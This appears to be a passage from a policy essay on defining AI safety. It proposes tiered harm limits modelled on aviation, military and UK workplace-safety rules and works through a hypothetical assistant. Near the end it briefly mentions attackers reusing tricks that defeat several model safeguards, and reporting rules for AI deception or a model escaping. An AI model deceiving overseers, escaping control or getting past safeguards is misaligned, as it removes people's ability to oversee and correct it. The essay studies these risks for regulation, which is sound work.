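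But whether people agree about a harm doesn't depend on its size. Hardly anyone defends a model that leaks a patient's medical records or helps a teenager plan a suicide, though each case involves one victim. The states' exclusion of lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk", by contrast, is politically contentious, and the harm from that activity could be enormous. Political disagreement is a reason to leave disputed harms out of a regulator's definition, at least until legislators have debated them, but it doesn't justify leaving out harms just because they are small.

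### Institutions and resilience

Both definitions usually treat safety as a property of a model, but how dangerous a model is also depends on the society that uses it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a knife, where asking whether it is safe in general is different from asking whether it is safe on a playground.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, build a research programme on this idea. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit its effects. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's strongest critics, who in their view share that assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as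 fixed. They see alignment, or making a model behave as people want, as only one of many defences society needs, and resilience as the most neglected of them.

An invented example shows why resilience matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses AI to release an engineered virus, and a 50% chance that the virus then spreads out of control. The yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.5%. If better disease monitoring and faster vaccines reduce the 50% to 10%, the risk falls to 0.1% without any developer changing its model. Developers could achieve the same reduction only by preventing four out of five releases of the virus. If capable models remain widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, that effort could fail because of the least careful developer.

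Resilience also helps with everyday harms. A bank that can reverse a fraudulent payment makes an AI scam less damaging, and a job applicant who can appeal to a human reviewer suffers less from a biased hiring model. On this view, regulators would need to consider much more than test scores even if they cared only about catastrophe.

The danger is that developers will count on defences that other people have to build. The Frontier Model Forum says decisions about acceptable risk already take societal resilience into account, along with capability and safeguards. A company could then release a riskier model because it assumed hospitals were ready for an epidemic. OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs a society-wide response has a similar weakness. A developer should rely on resilience only where somebody has tested it.

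Kapoor and colleagues also identify a problem for the wide definition. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. A regulator that counted every injury these cars caused but none that they prevented could ban them and leave the roads more dangerous. A wide definition therefore needs a baseline to compare the system with.

### A limit for every level of harm

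Other industries have long dealt with both rare disasters and common injuries. They usually divide harms by severity and set a limit for each level.

The American and European regulators of large passenger aircraft require manufacturers to assess what happens when systems such as the brakes or the flight controls fail. The worse the result, the less likely the failure has to be:

| Type of failure | Typical result | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
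|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, discomfort and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |

These numbers come from the regulators' guidance, which also explains the figure for catastrophes. Historically, serious accidents happened about once every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one every 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they limited each to a hundredth of that risk, or about one in a billion hours. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The limits also cover less serious harm, so an aircraft that regularly injured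 its passengers would not pass even if it never crashed.

The US Department of Defense uses a matrix instead. Under its safety standard MIL-STD-882E, engineers give each hazard a severity and a likelihood, then read off the level of risk:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
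| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the matrix, a hazard is catastrophic if it could cause one death or $10 million in losses, far below California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A marginal hazard, such as an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, still counts as a serious risk if it happens often enough. The matrix doesn't forbid any level of risk, but it requires more senior officials to accept higher risks, so junior officials can't quietly approve them.

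Britain's Health and Safety Executive distinguishes the risk to one person from the risk of a large accident. Its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is intolerable for a worker, and above one in 10,000 for a member of the public. It separately treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A factory could meet the limit for large accidents and still be too dangerous for the people who work there.

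All three schemes can be adapted into one rule for AI. If R₁ is the risk of the most severe class of harm and L₁ is its limit, and so on for n classes, then:

**A system is acceptable only if R₁ < L₁ and R₂ < L₂ and … and Rₙ < Lₙ.**

Avoiding catastrophe is the first condition for safety, so it is necessary but not sufficient. A very low risk of catastrophe can't make up for a high rate of smaller harms, as it could if a company combined all its risks into one score. Meeting all the limits may not be sufficient either. In Britain, a company whose risks are below the intolerable level must still reduce them unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive generally presses for further reductions until the yearly risk of death is below about one in a million.

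That last figure would be a bad one to copy, because the hypothetical chatbot that caused 1,000 expected deaths a year among a billion users would be right at the level the HSE considers broadly acceptable. The HSE was thinking of risks at places such as factories, which have far fewer neighbours than the chatbot has users. A rule for AI also needs a limit on total expected deaths.

### One system under the rule

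Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that 100 million people will use for advice, paperwork and loan applications. The limit for large accidents used below comes from the HSE, and the other numbers are invented.

| Class of harm | Limit | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
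| Other deaths that the assistant contributes to | 20 a year | **50** | 15 | 16 |
| Serious harm without death, such as a leaked medical record or a wrongly refused loan | 5,000 cases a year | 4,000 | **6,000** | 4,500 |
| Minor errors that users can correct | 1 in 100 answers | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 180 |

A rule about catastrophe alone would let the company release the first version, but the combined rule doesn't, because the assistant contributes to too many individual deaths, mostly by responding badly to people in crisis. The company then has human reviewers read conversations that seem dangerous. Deaths fall to 15, but the reviewers see a lot of private information and some of it leaks, so the second version fails on serious harm. In the third version, reviewers see only the relevant part of each conversation. A few more errors get through, but every risk is below its limit.

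A company that measured only deaths would have stopped at the second version and reported an improvement. Setting limits also requires someone to decide openly how many deaths are acceptable, which is uncomfortable. A company that releases the first version without a limit has accepted 50 deaths, even though a limit of 20 may seem more callous. The Frontier Model Forum says that decisions about acceptable risks and benefits need inclusive public discussion, and developers shouldn't set these numbers alone.

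The table leaves out deaths the assistant prevents. Aircraft regulators don't let a manufacturer offset crashes against lives saved by air ambulances, but drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its side effects. For an assistant that also helps people in crisis, the drug regulators' approach seems fairer, provided the company has to prove the benefit as carefully as the harm.

### What doesn't carry over from older industries

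The numbers in the example are very hard to measure. If a system has run n times without a certain failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a more frequent failure would probably have happened at least once. Showing that a disaster is less likely than one in 5,000 a year would therefore take 15,000 years of operation without one. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by testing parts separately and combining their failure rates. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates to combine.

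The same formula gives more encouraging results for common harms. A developer that checks 300,000 conversations and finds no leaked records can be fairly confident that leaks occur in fewer than one in 100,000 similar conversations. Deaths are harder to measure, because someone has to work out whether the chatbot contributed to them. The developer will usually know least about the most severe class of harm.

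Engineers have already had to assess the safety of ordinary software without failure rates. MIL-STD-882E says that its usual method of combining severity and probability isn't enough for software. It instead requires more rigorous testing the more control the software has over dangerous equipment and the worse a failure could be. AI developers could likewise require the strongest evidence for systems that act without supervision. But much of the testing used for ordinary software compares it with a written specification, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a chatbot should say.

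A nuclear power station also has one purpose, so its engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers of a general-purpose model must consider a far broader range of risks. A regulator could reduce this problem by applying the limits to particular uses, such as hiring or medical advice, but the most flexible models will always have uses that nobody has listed.

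The most basic difference from the failure of a metal part is that criminals deliberately try to get round an AI system's safeguards. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss only one in a million if their failures were independent. But an attacker who finds a trick that beats both can use it every time and publish it for others. Bommasani and colleagues note that a trick that works on one language model often works on many others. A probability of failure per conversation is therefore a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse, and a developer has to ask how much time, skill and money an attack would take.

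These problems make it unwise to copy the old numbers, and false precision could be worse than an honest description. But they affect a catastrophe-only rule at least as much, because catastrophe is the class of harm with the least data and the most determined attackers. A developer can set separate conditions for each level of harm even if it has to state some of them in words.

### Small incidents as warnings

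Someone who cares only about catastrophe may still want companies to track small harms, because small accidents might warn of large ones. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small accidents would prevent the large ones.

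The rate of minor incidents can be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had mistakenly taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Barnett and Wang (2000) found a slight tendency for American airlines with more non-fatal incidents to have lower passenger death rates. Careful airlines may simply report more incidents, which is another reason not to judge safety by counting reports.

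A small incident is a useful warning when it has the same cause as a possible disaster. A faulty pressure gauge at a refinery may be evidence about the risk of an explosion, but a worker slipping on the stairs is not. A chatbot's rude answers are likewise poor evidence about the risk of biological weapons. The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, did little damage but involved steps that a much worse attack would also require. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that hate speech and bomb-making instructions have a common origin in training data, but a developer can train a model to refuse one and not the other, so the rate of hate speech may not predict much about more dangerous outputs.

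Warnings also help only if somebody acts on them. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris. According to Bommasani and colleagues, researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses long before he released the program, but policymakers responded to individual incidents and left the weaknesses in place.

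Bommasani and colleagues want reporting rules broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers, but they also advise starting narrow, which is hard to combine with that goal. Arnold and Llerena propose making loss of control or deception enough for a report, which is one way to reconcile the two. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to report and letting users do so voluntarily. This makes sense because a developer is more likely to know that a model has escaped, while a user or a grieving family is more likely to know what a chatbot said.
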